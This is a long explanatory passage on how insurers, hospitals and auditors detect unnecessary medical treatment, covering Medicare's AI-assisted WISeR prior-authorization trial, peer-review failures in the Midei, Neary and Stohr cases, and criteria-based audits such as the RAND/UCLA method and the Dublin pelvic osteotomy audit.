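For prior authorization, the doctor sends the insurer a request with diagnosis and procedure codes, clinical notes and test reports. A reviewer compares these with written criteria for coverage. The reviewer generally works from what the doctor has sent and does not examine the patient. If the insurer refuses, the doctor may still provide the treatment, but a patient who can't pay for it herself often goes without.

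This makes prior authorization good at catching a treatment that falls short of a published threshold. A reviewer would question the request to repair a 4.2 cm bulge in an artery, because the surgeon has recorded the size honestly. But the cardiologist who writes "80%" for a 30% narrowing would probably get his stent approved. Checking paperwork still puts a dishonest doctor at some risk, which may be one reason Perwaiz avoided inpatient bookings.

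Private insurers in the United States use prior authorization heavily, but traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely did. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calculates that traditional Medicare's existing programmes reviewed 3.1 million of 1.2 billion claims in the 2023 fiscal year. The private plans that many Medicare members choose instead made 1.8 prior authorization decisions per member in 2023, compared with 0.01 in traditional Medicare.

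### Medicare's WISeR model

On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial of wider prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Those states have 6.4 million Medicare members. In each state, one technology company reviews the requests using artificial intelligence and other software.

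CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) sets out the rules. The services include:

- steroid injections into the spine for pain
- fusion of vertebrae in the neck
- bone cement for spinal fractures
- keyhole surgery for arthritic knees
- implanted nerve stimulators
- skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal.

CMS picked services that already had published coverage criteria and excluded emergencies and treatments that hospitals provide only to inpatients. In April it postponed two of the planned services, deep brain stimulation and a procedure to treat narrowing of the lower spine, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

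A doctor treating a Medicare patient can ask for approval in advance or treat first and have the claim reviewed before payment. Software alone may approve a request, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway, bill for it and appeal when Medicare refuses to pay.

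The human reviewer therefore protects patients against a wrongful refusal by a machine, but there is no similar protection against a wrongful approval, which would let a plausible but false record through. CMS has also considered exempting doctors who win approval for at least 90% of their requests. This would spare honest doctors a good deal of paperwork, but a dishonest doctor whose notes always meet the criteria would also qualify. CMS could withdraw the exemption if a later review found claims that broke Medicare's rules.

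Critics doubt that the clinician's review is enough, even for refusals. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, they argue that busy reviewers will often defer to the software, a tendency called automation bias.

### Paying the reviewer from the savings

CMS pays each company a percentage of what Medicare saves when a request does not end in a paid claim. If Medicare paid an average of $1,000 for a service over the past year, and its regular contractors already refused 3% of such claims, CMS counts a refusal that stands as a saving of $970. The company's share can be as high as 25%, according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter that opposes the programme. At that rate, the refusal would earn the company about $240, while an approval would earn it nothing.

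The same newsletter reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". CMS had anticipated at least part of the problem. It pays only once when a company refuses the same request repeatedly within 120 days, and it takes the money back if the doctor wins an appeal. It also audits the companies' decisions and cuts the pay of those that perform badly.

The repayment rule works only if somebody contests the refusal. If a patient in pain gives up, or her doctor can't spare the staff to resubmit the request, the company keeps its fee whether or not she needed the treatment. The audits could catch some of these cases, but their effect depends largely on how many abandoned requests the auditors read and how large the penalties are.

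There is still a serious case for the programme. Doctors in traditional Medicare earn more when they provide more services, and CMS cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. After CMS introduced prior authorization for a few outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of a similar scheme for routine ambulance journeys found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. That is encouraging, but it may not hold for pain treatment, which is very different from routine ambulance transport.

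Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organisation, which found that skin substitutes made up $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on the selected services in 2024. Their average cost per use had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. A lower price would save much of that money without anyone having to judge whether a patient needed the product.

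### The first ten months

The launch went badly in several states. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained the letters by suing the agency. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. In Washington, CMS questioned the company's "denial patterns", and in Ohio the online portal missed two opening dates.

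The New Jersey company took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company blamed technical problems and a rushed start but said these had not affected its clinical reviews. The letters are evidence of poor administration, but they do not prove that any particular patient lost treatment she needed.

Sixteen Washington hospitals told their state association in April that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had received spinal injections every quarter for years. He spent ten hours travelling over two trips to get one injection, and skipped a third appointment that he said was only for paperwork. These accounts come from people with complaints, and CMS says the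 programme aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that about 62% of requests were approved on the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. The other 38% could include unnecessary treatments, justified treatments with a missing form, and reviewer mistakes. The figure doesn't distinguish between them, just as a non-confirmation rate doesn't distinguish bad surgery from honest disagreement.

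The programme also faces political opposition. In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it, because it substantially affects the rights and obligations of providers and patients. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the programme, but Congress instead passed a temporary spending law, which keeps the programme running and expires on 11 December 2026.

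### Avoided treatment against delay

WISeR has reduced use of the services it covers. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, use of spinal steroid injections was 15.0% lower, and use of the other selected services 19.5% lower, than expected from the trend elsewhere. Use of services outside the programme did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that prior authorization caused the drop.

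Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only be delayed, since a backlog of several weeks lowers the count in a six-month study even if every patient is eventually treated. To avoid the paperwork, some doctors may also have stopped offering a service, even to patients who would have qualified.

Whether a check like this does more good than harm depends heavily on how many of the requested treatments are unnecessary. Suppose a reviewer gets 1,000 requests and refuses 80% of the unnecessary ones and, by mistake, 10% of the necessary ones. If 300 are unnecessary, the reviewer prevents 240 unnecessary treatments and wrongly refuses 70 necessary ones. If only 50 are unnecessary, the same reviewer prevents 40 and wrongly refuses 95. This favours limiting the check to services with a known record of overuse, as CMS has tried to do.

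The two kinds of error also do different amounts of harm. An unnecessary neck fusion is permanent and exposes the patient to the risks of surgery for no benefit, so a few weeks' wait to avoid one is reasonable. With an injection that lets someone walk without pain, the check usually prevents less harm, and the wait is most of what the patient stands to lose. An overall approval rate or savings total does not show this difference.

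CMS plans to watch for signs of harm such as emergency visits, deaths and new prescriptions for painkillers, and it considers separate quality measures for every service infeasible. These measures might reveal widespread harm, but they would probably miss an 80-year-old who stays at home in pain because her request was refused. To find patients like her, someone would have to examine the scans and the patients in a random sample of refused requests, including those that nobody appealed.

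## Peer review by hospital colleagues

After treatment, a hospital can use peer review to check whether the patient needed it. Other clinicians, usually from the same hospital, assess a clinician's cases. They know the specialty, and the scans and tissue slides are often in the same building, so they should be able to spot a false or weak indication more easily than an insurer can. How well this works depends on which cases they receive, how much of the evidence they examine, and what managers do with their findings.

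### How a review runs

Most reviews start with an event, such as an unexpected death, a return to the operating theatre, a patient's complaint or a nurse's incident report. Quality staff read the record and pass it to a doctor if something looks wrong. An unnecessary stent in a healthy patient usually leads to no such event, so no reviewer opens the file unless the department also checks some cases that went well.

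In some hospitals the quality staff choose the cases for review, and in others the head of department does. Selecting cases at random would prevent anyone with an interest in the result from choosing them.

The reviewer reads the referral letter, the clinician's notes, the operation report and the test results, but usually doesn't meet the patient. A busy reviewer may read only the written report of a heart X-ray, because looking at the film takes much longer. In a small department, the reviewer may be the clinician's only colleague.

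Hospitals commonly score cases on a short scale. A 1 might mean that most colleagues would have managed the case the same way, and a 3 that most would have managed it differently. If the form covers only the quality of care, a reviewer can give a 1 to a skillfully placed stent in an artery that did not need one.

After a poor score, a committee asks the clinician to explain. It can then close the case, send a letter, require training or supervision, or recommend that the hospital restrict the clinician's privileges. American law protects reviewers who act in good faith from many lawsuits, and state laws generally keep their deliberations out of malpractice trials. These protections are meant to make reviewers candid, but because of them a patient may never learn that a committee criticised her operation.

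### Ongoing and focused evaluation

Medicare and the Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, have required hospitals to continually collect and evaluate data on every doctor, as the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on Cardiac Stent Usage at St. Joseph Medical Center* (2010) notes. In the late 2000s, the Joint Commission divided this work into two procedures.

In an ongoing professional practice evaluation, a department chooses measures, such as complications, readmissions and complaints, and examines each doctor's figures at least once a year. A focused professional practice evaluation is a closer look for a limited period, in which colleagues review a set number of a doctor's cases, watch the doctor operate or send the files to an outside reviewer. Hospitals do this when a doctor gains new privileges, and also if the doctor's figures or an incident cause concern.

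A hospital learns very little from the ongoing evaluation about procedures that a doctor seldom performs. Suppose that 5% of patients normally have a complication after a certain operation, and that one surgeon, who does four a year, has a true rate of 15%. He has a 52% chance of having no complications in a year, compared with 81% for a surgeon with the normal rate who does the same number, so a year without complications is only weak evidence that a surgeon's rate is normal. The hospital can combine several years of his results or ask other hospitals for his figures. It can also review every case, which is practical when there are only four.

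More data will not make the evaluation much better at finding unnecessary treatment, because most of these measures count harm.

### Mark Midei and the choice of cases

Mark Midei chaired the cardiology department at St. Joseph Medical Center in Towson, Maryland. In August 2008 an executive at Abbott, which made the stents he favoured, heard that he had put in 30 in one day and wrote to congratulate him on perhaps setting a record.

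State inspectors later found that the hospital's peer-review process had let Midei select the cardiology cases for review, including his own. He could therefore have kept doubtful cases from his colleagues, which was a defect in the process whether or not he did so.

According to the Senate Finance Committee, the hospital knew of no problem until a patient complained in April 2009. The Maryland Board of Physicians, which licenses doctors in the state, had been receiving complaints alleging fraud since November 2008, but Midei kept treating patients. The hospital barred him in May and hired a panel of outside experts.

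The panel met three times, for three days each, between June 2009 and January 2010, and reviewed 1,878 cases from January 2007 to May 2009. The hospital then told 585 patients, 31% of the number of cases reviewed, that they might have received an unnecessary stent.

The figure of 585 is a good reason to suspect a pattern, but it is not a count of procedures proven unnecessary. The hospital told the committee that the degree of narrowing does not by itself determine whether a patient needs a stent, and that it did not have all of these patients' medical records. The panel also reviewed more than 200 cases a day, which probably left little time to reconstruct patients' symptoms.

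The licensing board examined five cases in detail. When it charged Midei in June 2010, the Baltimore Sun reported that he had recorded an 80% blockage in each, while a later review of the X-ray images showed less than 50%. To someone reading only his notes, all five stents would have appeared justified. Cardiologists' estimates of a narrowing vary when made by eye, but that variation is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points in the same direction all five times.

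In July 2011 the board revoked his licence after finding that he had implanted unnecessary stents and falsified records to justify them. The board ruled only on the cases before it, so its decision does not establish what treatment the other patients on the hospital's list needed.

Patients and malpractice lawyers also asked about stents implanted before January 2007, which the panel never reviewed. The hospital said it had looked for patients with a clinical need to know. The risk of a clot or another complication falls sharply after the first year or two, so the hospital reasoned that a patient treated in 2005 had little to gain medically from a letter. William Boden, a Buffalo cardiologist who had led a major trial of stents, told the committee that this was "not sound logic". A lower risk of clotting did not change the possibility that Midei had put stents into nearly normal arteries,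 and Boden thought those patients had a right to know too.

Boden's argument is stronger. The hospital's reasoning might justify writing to recent patients first, since some of them could still need treatment. But it gives no reason to leave the older films unread, and they could have shown when the problem began.

Midei sued the hospital for $60 million in October 2010, claiming that its letters to patients had irreparably damaged his career. The threat of such a suit gives hospitals a reason to wait for the licensing board before telling patients anything. If St. Joseph had waited for the board's final decision, the first patients would have heard more than a year later than they did.

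The hospital also now has independent reviewers assess its interventional cardiologists' cases without knowing who treated the patient, and department heads do not select their own cases for review or review them. Hiding the name should make reviewers less inclined to protect a friend or punish a rival, but it won't expose a blockage falsely recorded as 80% unless they also look at the angiogram. The state health department recommended extending the standards for hospital peer review to cover the volume of procedures and whether patients needed them.

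### Michael Neary and the nine files

Michael Neary, an obstetrician at Our Lady of Lourdes Hospital in Drogheda, Ireland, worked for 25 years in a maternity unit with hardly any peer review. In *The Lourdes Hospital Inquiry* (2006), Judge Maureen Harding Clark investigated how often the unit's doctors had performed peripartum hysterectomy, a hysterectomy within six weeks of a birth. Doctors usually perform it in an emergency, when they cannot stop bleeding by other means. It can save a woman's life, but she cannot bear another child afterwards.

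The unit performed 188 of these operations between 1974 and 1998. The inquiry attributed 129 of them to Neary, who disputes some of its figures. About 40% of his patients were having their first or second baby. An English specialist advised that a hospital of this size might expect about one hysterectomy at caesarean section a year.

| | Caesarean sections per hysterectomy, 1993–98 |
|---|---|
| Neary | 17 |
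| Finian Lynch, a colleague in the same unit | about 21 |
| National Maternity Hospital, Dublin | 405 |
| Coombe hospital, Dublin | 600 |

Anyone who compared Neary with Lynch would have seen little to worry about, although Lynch's patients tended to be older and have more children. Drogheda's high rate became obvious only when it was compared with other hospitals' rates. Harding Clark thought the big Dublin hospitals were an imperfect comparison for a smaller provincial unit, so she also collected figures from provincial hospitals. Drogheda's rate was far higher than any of them.

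The unit had a third consultant for most of this time, Liam O'Brien, who did only two of these operations between 1974 and 1996. The inquiry found that if he knew what the others were doing, he felt it was not his business. The unit held no audits or regular case meetings, reviewed a patient's care only if she complained, and published no clinical reports after the one for 1984.

The matron was worried by the number of operations in the late 1970s. Around the same time, a temporary midwifery tutor followed up the cases and concluded that neither the surgeon's notes nor the pathology reports justified the operations. According to a summary of the inquiry by Ireland's Department of Health and Children (2006), she did not raise this with the pathologist, the senior obstetrician or anyone outside the hospital.

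Other staff told the inquiry that the operations were too far apart for anyone to see a pattern. That is only partly convincing, because the unit performed six in January 1996 alone. But Harding Clark wrote that many cases looked like acceptable practice when taken one at a time, and that her team had to keep reminding themselves how many there were.

In October 1998, two midwives meeting the health board's solicitor about another matter told him that one of them was worried about Neary. The board, which had taken over the hospital the year before, had managers search the operating-theatre register. They found 27 hysterectomies at caesarean section since the start of 1996, 21 of them Neary's. The managers thought the problem was recent because notes taped into the register listed only one hysterectomy for 1994 and one for 1995. The inquiry later counted nine for 1994 and eleven for 1995.

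The board asked Neary to take leave while the Irish Institute of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists reviewed his work. His side then asked three senior Dublin obstetricians to look at 17 of his files from the previous three years. They met him and set aside eight files because he said those women had agreed to the operation as a form of sterilisation. They accepted his explanations for the other nine. Two wrote that every case could be justified and that he had probably saved several mothers' lives. The third found that he had "no case to answer" and that local mothers were fortunate to have him.

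Neary went back to work under restrictions. The health board sent the same nine cases to Michael Maresh, a consultant obstetrician in Manchester. In December 1998 Maresh reported that Neary's clinical judgment was significantly impaired and that he appeared to have put women at risk. The board sent Neary on leave again within days.

The first three reviewers were experienced and had the files, but Neary's side had chosen them, they had little time, and they heard his account in person with nobody there to dispute it. They later said they had meant only to let him keep working until the full review. Harding Clark attributed their reports to "compassion and collegiality" and said that 17 such operations by one doctor in three years should have alarmed them. That number was available before they opened any files. They had asked whether each operation could be defended, which is nearly always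 possible when the patient was bleeding and the surgeon describes the bleeding.

The Institute's own review, in April 1999, was more thorough. Its three obstetricians studied 39 cases since 1992 and interviewed Neary, his colleagues, midwives, anaesthetists and pathologists. They judged 18 of the hysterectomies unacceptable, 5 doubtful and 16 acceptable. They thought Neary resorted to hysterectomy after too little blood loss and diagnosed abnormalities of the womb and placenta too often. He also seemed not to discuss it with the pathologists when the tissue did not support his diagnosis.

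The number of operations that were really sterilisations remains in dispute. The hospital's Catholic owners, the Medical Missionaries of Mary, did not allow doctors to tie a woman's fallopian tubes for contraception, and Neary argued that this ban explained much of his hysterectomy rate. The inquiry strongly suspected that the ban explained some operations, which the order denied. But the Department of Health and Children reports that the inquiry rejected his claim that the hospital's ethos accounted for 75% of his hysterectomies. He had also told the Medical Council, the Irish licensing body, that he did not carry out sterilisations. In any case, by the 1990s the Institute considered hysterectomy an unacceptable way to sterilise a woman.

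In 2003 the Medical Council upheld ten complaints of unwarranted hysterectomy against Neary and struck him off. Nobody who had worked with him suggested an ulterior motive, and he had operated in front of anaesthetists and trainees and recorded the procedures openly. This makes the failure of oversight worse in one respect, because his colleagues did not have to see through a deception.

The hospital's later figures are also evidence against him. When he returned in November 1998, he had to call another consultant before removing a womb, and he removed none in the weeks that followed. Between 1999 and 2005 the unit performed eight peripartum hysterectomies in 20,553 deliveries, or one in about 2,570. Before the requirement to call a second consultant, the rate had been one in 282. Sterilisation policy and the treatment of bleeding changed over the same period, so the requirement doesn't explain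 the whole fall.

### The missing records

Reviewers can judge only the files they are given. By the time of the inquiry, the charts for 44 of the 188 hysterectomies had disappeared, and in 40 of those cases the birth register was missing too. The theatre register for the years before October 1991 was also missing. Harding Clark concluded that one or more people who knew the hospital's filing well had deliberately removed most of these records, but she could not establish who. Neary denied knowing how the old theatre register had disappeared.

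Somebody had also altered three entries in the surviving register, changing each hysterectomy to the removal of an ovary and fallopian tube. The inquiry discovered this partly by luck. In October 1998 a manager had marked an X beside each hysterectomy and listed the patients' names, and faint traces of two erased Xs were still visible. The pathology laboratory's records confirmed that all three operations were hysterectomies, because they showed that it had received a womb from each woman.

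The laboratory's records survived as evidence because another department had made and kept them. They could show that a surgeon had removed a womb, but without the patients' charts, nobody will ever be able to say whether many of these women needed the operation.

### How often reviewers agree

Well-qualified reviewers reached opposite conclusions about the nine Drogheda files, partly because the first reviewers were doing a colleague a favour. But reviewers with no such loyalty also disagree with one another.

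A simple percentage exaggerates their agreement, because two people who mostly say "acceptable" will often agree by accident. Kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 files and each rejects the treatment in ten of them as unnecessary. Both reject four of the files, and each rejects six that the other accepts. Both accept the remaining 84, so they agree on 88 files out of 100. If each had picked ten files at random, they would on average have both rejected one file and both accepted 81, agreeing on 82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

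These two reviewers agree on 88% of cases, but when one rejects a treatment, there is a 60% chance that the other would have accepted it. Kappa can also mislead because it tends to be low when nearly all the cases fall into one category, so it is best to report both kappa and percentage agreement.

Goldman (1992), in *The Reliability of Peer Assessments of Quality of Care*, pooled earlier studies and found that doctors agreed about the quality of care only slightly more often than by chance. Hayward and Hofer (2001), in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, had 14 trained physicians review 111 deaths in American veterans' hospitals and judge whether better care could have prevented them. The reliability of the ratings was 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These studies measured agreement about quality and preventable death. Reviewers may well agree more about whether treatment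 was needed when the question is as narrow as whether a film shows an 80% blockage.

Reviewers often disagree about the same case, so one reviewer's opinion is weak evidence for or against a clinician. A hospital can get stronger evidence by giving several reviewers written criteria and having them score each case separately before they discuss it.

Knowing how the patient fared also affects reviewers. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a result as more predictable than it was, often accompanies judging a decision by its outcome. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists accounts of 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell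 by 31 percentage points when they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one.

This bias can lead reviewers to blame doctors for bad luck, which is the danger people usually discuss, but with unnecessary treatment it probably favours the doctor more often, since the patient tends to recover well. The Dublin obstetricians were reading about mothers who had survived, and two of the obstetricians concluded that Neary had saved lives. A reviewer can judge whether a treatment was justified from the facts available before it was given, so the hospital can withhold the rest of the file until he has answered.

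### A critical review that managers misread

A sound review does not protect patients if managers misunderstand it. Marsden, Scott and Salmon (2025) describe such a case in *An independent investigation into potential missed opportunities*, written for the consultancy Verita. The case concerned how well a surgeon operated more than whether her patients needed surgery, although reviewers also criticised some of her decisions.

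Kuldeep Stohr became a consultant children's orthopaedic surgeon at Cambridge University Hospitals in 2012. In December 2015 a colleague formally raised concerns about her technique and decision-making. The hospital trust asked Robert Hill, a senior surgeon from outside the trust, to review the records of ten of her cases. His 2016 report confirmed problems with both her technique and her decision-making, and recommended steps for her and the trust to take.

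A deputy medical director then summarised the report for Stohr, the colleague who had complained and the director of their division. Marsden and colleagues found that his summary was inconsistent with Hill's findings and diluted them. Managers came to see the matter as a conflict between colleagues and took the report as evidence that Stohr could safely carry on. They did not restrict her surgery or supervise it more closely, and nobody drew up a plan for her to improve. The investigators also found no sign that the trust had filed incident reports or formally notified the families of patients the review had identified as harmed.

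Stohr did more in response to the report than her managers did. She set up a weekly multidisciplinary team meeting and attended a similar one at a nearby hospital. But she too had received the diluted version, and she had an unusually heavy surgical workload with little oversight.

The report stayed with the few people who had commissioned and handled it. Managers were apparently reassured that no one in the department was still raising concerns, but most of her colleagues did not know there had been any. The trust's incident data prompted no concern either.

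Stohr went on leave in March 2024, and the surgeons who took over her patients became worried by what they saw. The trust commissioned another outside surgeon, James Hunter, who reviewed planned operations by every surgeon in the team so that he could compare her work with theirs. He found that a number of her patients had suffered significant harm from complex hip surgery over two years. A separate clinical review is examining the care of individual patients. Her colleagues learned only in early 2025 that Hill had described similar problems almost nine years earlier.

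## Re-reading a sample of cases against written criteria

The obstetricians who first cleared Michael Neary asked whether he could defend each operation and decided he could. In a clinical audit, a reviewer instead writes down in advance what would justify a treatment, then compares a set of cases with those criteria. The reviewer may still be wrong, but other people can read and dispute the criteria, and every surgeon has to meet the same ones, however well liked.

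### Tissue committees and Lembcke's audits

Many American hospitals had a simple version of this review by the mid-twentieth century. A pathologist examined the organs that surgeons removed, and a tissue committee of the hospital's doctors compared the results with each surgeon's preoperative diagnosis. If a surgeon had diagnosed appendicitis and the appendix was healthy, the committee could ask him why. Because the pathologist had examined the organ itself, the surgeon could not satisfy the committee by writing better notes. The nurse who reviewed Perwaiz's cases allegedly had evidence of this kind of mismatch.

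The committees had to accept that surgeons would sometimes remove healthy tissue. Before hospitals had CT scanners, surgeons accepted that perhaps 15% to 20% of the appendices they removed would be normal, because other appendices would burst if they waited for certainty. A surgeon who never removed a normal appendix was probably waiting too long to operate. A committee therefore learned more from a surgeon's rate of normal appendices over a year than from any single specimen.

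Hysterectomies were harder to judge from the tissue removed. Many women over 40, including some without symptoms, have fibroids (benign growths) or slight inflammation in the womb, so finding either doesn't show that the operation was needed. A healthy-looking womb can also bleed heavily for years, so the operation may have been justified even if the specimen is normal. Stent placements and spinal fusions usually leave the pathologist nothing useful to examine.

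In a 1956 paper on major pelvic surgery in women, the American physician Paul Lembcke set out written criteria for when each type of operation was justified. He wanted facts that somebody else could verify, so he did not rely on the surgeon's diagnosis alone. He also compared a hospital's share of justified operations with the share at well-regarded hospitals, since no hospital meets the criteria every time. He reported that unjustified operations became much less common after an audit. Surgeons who know the criteria can write their records to fit them, so some of the fall in such figures may not reflect a real change in practice.

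### The RAND/UCLA method

If an auditor writes the criteria alone, others can object that another expert would have written different ones. In the 1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a method for a panel to write the criteria.

The researchers review the evidence on a procedure. They then write scenarios, often several hundred, that combine details such as symptoms, test results and earlier treatment. One scenario for a coronary stent might be a patient with mild chest pain who has one artery narrowed by at least 70% and has not yet tried medication. Each scenario has to be narrow enough that a doctor would judge the procedure equally appropriate for nearly everyone who fits it.

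A panel, typically of nine doctors from several specialties, receives the evidence and the list. Each member first rates every scenario alone, from 1 to 9, ignoring cost. A 9 means the expected benefit greatly exceeds the expected harm, a 1 means the reverse, and a 5 means the two are about equal. The members then meet, compare their ratings, discuss the differences and rate every scenario again, under no pressure to agree.

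The researchers sort the scenarios by the median rating:

- **Appropriate:** the median is 7 to 9 and the panel does not disagree.
- **Uncertain:** the median is 4 to 6, or the panel disagrees.
- **Inappropriate:** the median is 1 to 3 and the panel does not disagree.

On a nine-member panel, disagreement usually means that at least three ratings fall between 1 and 3 and at least three between 7 and 9. Suppose a scenario receives 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, but three members think the operation does more harm than good, so the scenario is classified as uncertain. Ratings of 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 have the same median but show no disagreement, so the scenario is classified as appropriate.

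This rule keeps grey-zone operations out of the inappropriate category, so a surgeon whose cases are rated inappropriate can't plausibly reply that half the profession would have done the same.

The ratings still depend on who is on the panel. Doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it more favourably than doctors who don't, and British panels have been stricter than American ones about heart procedures. Reviewers must also match each patient to a scenario. If they rely on the cardiologist's report for how narrowed the artery is, a false figure of 80% can lead them to rate an unnecessary stent as appropriate. Registry ratings of stent procedures have the same weakness.

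### Children's hip surgery in Dublin

An audit of children's hip operations in Dublin avoided this weakness because the auditor measured the X-rays again. The children had been diagnosed with developmental dysplasia of the hip, in which the socket forms too shallow to hold the ball of the thigh bone securely. Mild cases often correct themselves as the child grows. If the socket stays shallow, a surgeon may perform a pelvic osteotomy, cutting through the pelvis above the socket and tilting the socket over the ball. The operation is mainly meant to prevent later problems such as arthritis, so parents can't tell from a healthy-looking child whether she needed it.

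Children's Health Ireland's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) traces the audit to a staff member's protected disclosure that three hospitals might be using different criteria for surgery. Children's Health Ireland runs two of them, Temple Street and Crumlin, and the third is the National Orthopaedic Hospital Cappagh. In July 2024 the hospitals agreed to a joint audit, and they gave the job to a children's orthopaedic surgeon from Bristol.

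*Independent audit of indications for pelvic osteotomy in DDH* (Thomas, 2025) covers 147 cases from 2021 to 2023, in children aged one to six. The records Thomas received did not name the patients and identified the 14 surgeons only by the letters A to N. He drew ten cases at random for each surgeon at each hospital, or all of them if there were fewer than ten. Most of the Temple Street surgeons also operated at Cappagh, so he could read up to 20 cases for each of them. He had planned to read 20 to 50 per surgeon but had to report as soon as possible.

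He measured the acetabular index, the angle at which the roof of the hip socket slopes on an X-ray. A steeper roof means a shallower socket. He then compared the angle with published norms for children of the same age and sex.

The same angle can mean different things in different children. If doctors have already had to put a dislocated hip back in place, a fairly ordinary angle can still lead to a shallow socket later. Thomas used data from Iowa to estimate that risk. For a stable hip with no earlier treatment, he thought surgeons should not routinely operate if the angle was below the 90th centile, the level that nine in ten children in the reference population fall below. He accepted that surgery could be reasonable if the angle stayed above that level over time. If the angle was between one and two standard deviations above the mean, he would expect doctors to keep watching first, because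 many of these hips improve.

| Hospital | Cases sampled | Operations | Met the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temple Street | 49 | 85 | 34 (40%) |
| Cappagh | 51 | 70 | 15 (21%) |
| Crumlin | 47 | 63 | 62 (98%) |

There are more operations than cases because some children had surgery on both hips. If each case was one child and surgeons operated once on each hip, about 36 of the 49 children at Temple Street had surgery on both. Thomas cites research suggesting that about a third of children with the condition have it on both sides. He expects a somewhat higher share among those who need surgery, because children with both hips affected do worse, but he still judges the Temple Street and Cappagh rates too high.

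He had expected most of the children to have had earlier treatment for an unstable hip, and at Crumlin most had. At the other two hospitals, many had no record of a dislocation, and often no record of treatment soon after birth. These children had an X-ray because of a family history, a clicking hip or uneven thigh creases, and it showed a socket that their surgeon considered too shallow.

His original audit form was not designed for these children, so he had to apply further criteria retrospectively. He also changed these criteria after an earlier draft, reproduced in The Ditch's *'NOT FOR DISCLOSURE'* (2025), in which he treated an angle within two standard deviations of the mean as reassuring. The final version uses the 90th centile, which is about 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and therefore more lenient towards the surgeons. Changing criteria after seeing the cases is normally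 a serious weakness, but it matters less here because the counts of justified operations are identical in both versions.

### The surgeons' reasons

The surgeons gave Thomas their reasons for every operation in the sample. Some had relied on features on the X-ray, such as a notch at the edge of the socket or a "short sourcil" (the sourcil is the dense line of bone across the socket's roof). He knew of no evidence that either feature predicts lasting dysplasia in untreated hips at this age. Others had written down percentage risks of arthritis taken from the Iowa data on treated hips or from studies of adults, and he considered both uses unreasonable.

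One surgeon suggested that newborn screening may miss babies with slightly unstable hips, and that these hips become stable but are left with shallow sockets. Thomas called this a reasonable hypothesis. But nobody has established which of these children, if any, will develop problems serious enough to justify cutting the pelvis.

Another explanation, from Children's Health Ireland, is that surgeons at Temple Street and Cappagh set a different threshold because they used a less invasive technique. They worked through a smaller cut and fixed the bone with pins that dissolve. An operation that does less harm does need less benefit to justify it, but it still has no benefit for a child whose socket would have deepened on its own. The published follow-up of the technique covers 50 hips for an average of two years, and all but one of the operations were on one side only.

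Thomas wrote that the operations' failure to meet his criteria "does not prove that none of them were indicated", and that surgeons around the world use different thresholds. Two people can also measure the same X-ray differently, and the two standard ways of measuring the angle typically differ by about two degrees. He concluded that measurement error could not account for the results at Temple Street and Cappagh, and that they required further inquiry. The Ditch made a stronger claim, that his draft had found 80% of the operations at one hospital "unnecessary".

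The evidence on the condition is also limited. *Developmental dysplasia of the hip*, a review in an Australian medical journal, describes varying decisions by surgeons and a reliance on small studies at single hospitals. This makes it harder to prove that a particular operation was wrong, but also harder to justify operating on a child who has no symptoms and could have another X-ray in a year.

Thomas thought most of the children were probably doing well, but one developed a complication in a hip that had not met the criteria. Thomas also warned that a socket tilted too far over the ball can pinch the joint and may increase the risk of arthritis.

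### Why Crumlin matters

Crumlin's surgeons met Thomas's standard in 62 of 63 operations, which makes it hard for surgeons at Temple Street and Cappagh to argue that nobody meets it in a real clinic. The result is also a rough check on Thomas, who would probably have rejected more than one of Crumlin's operations if he often failed sound ones. Auditing only Temple Street and Cappagh would have given a much less useful comparison, since many of the same surgeons worked at both.

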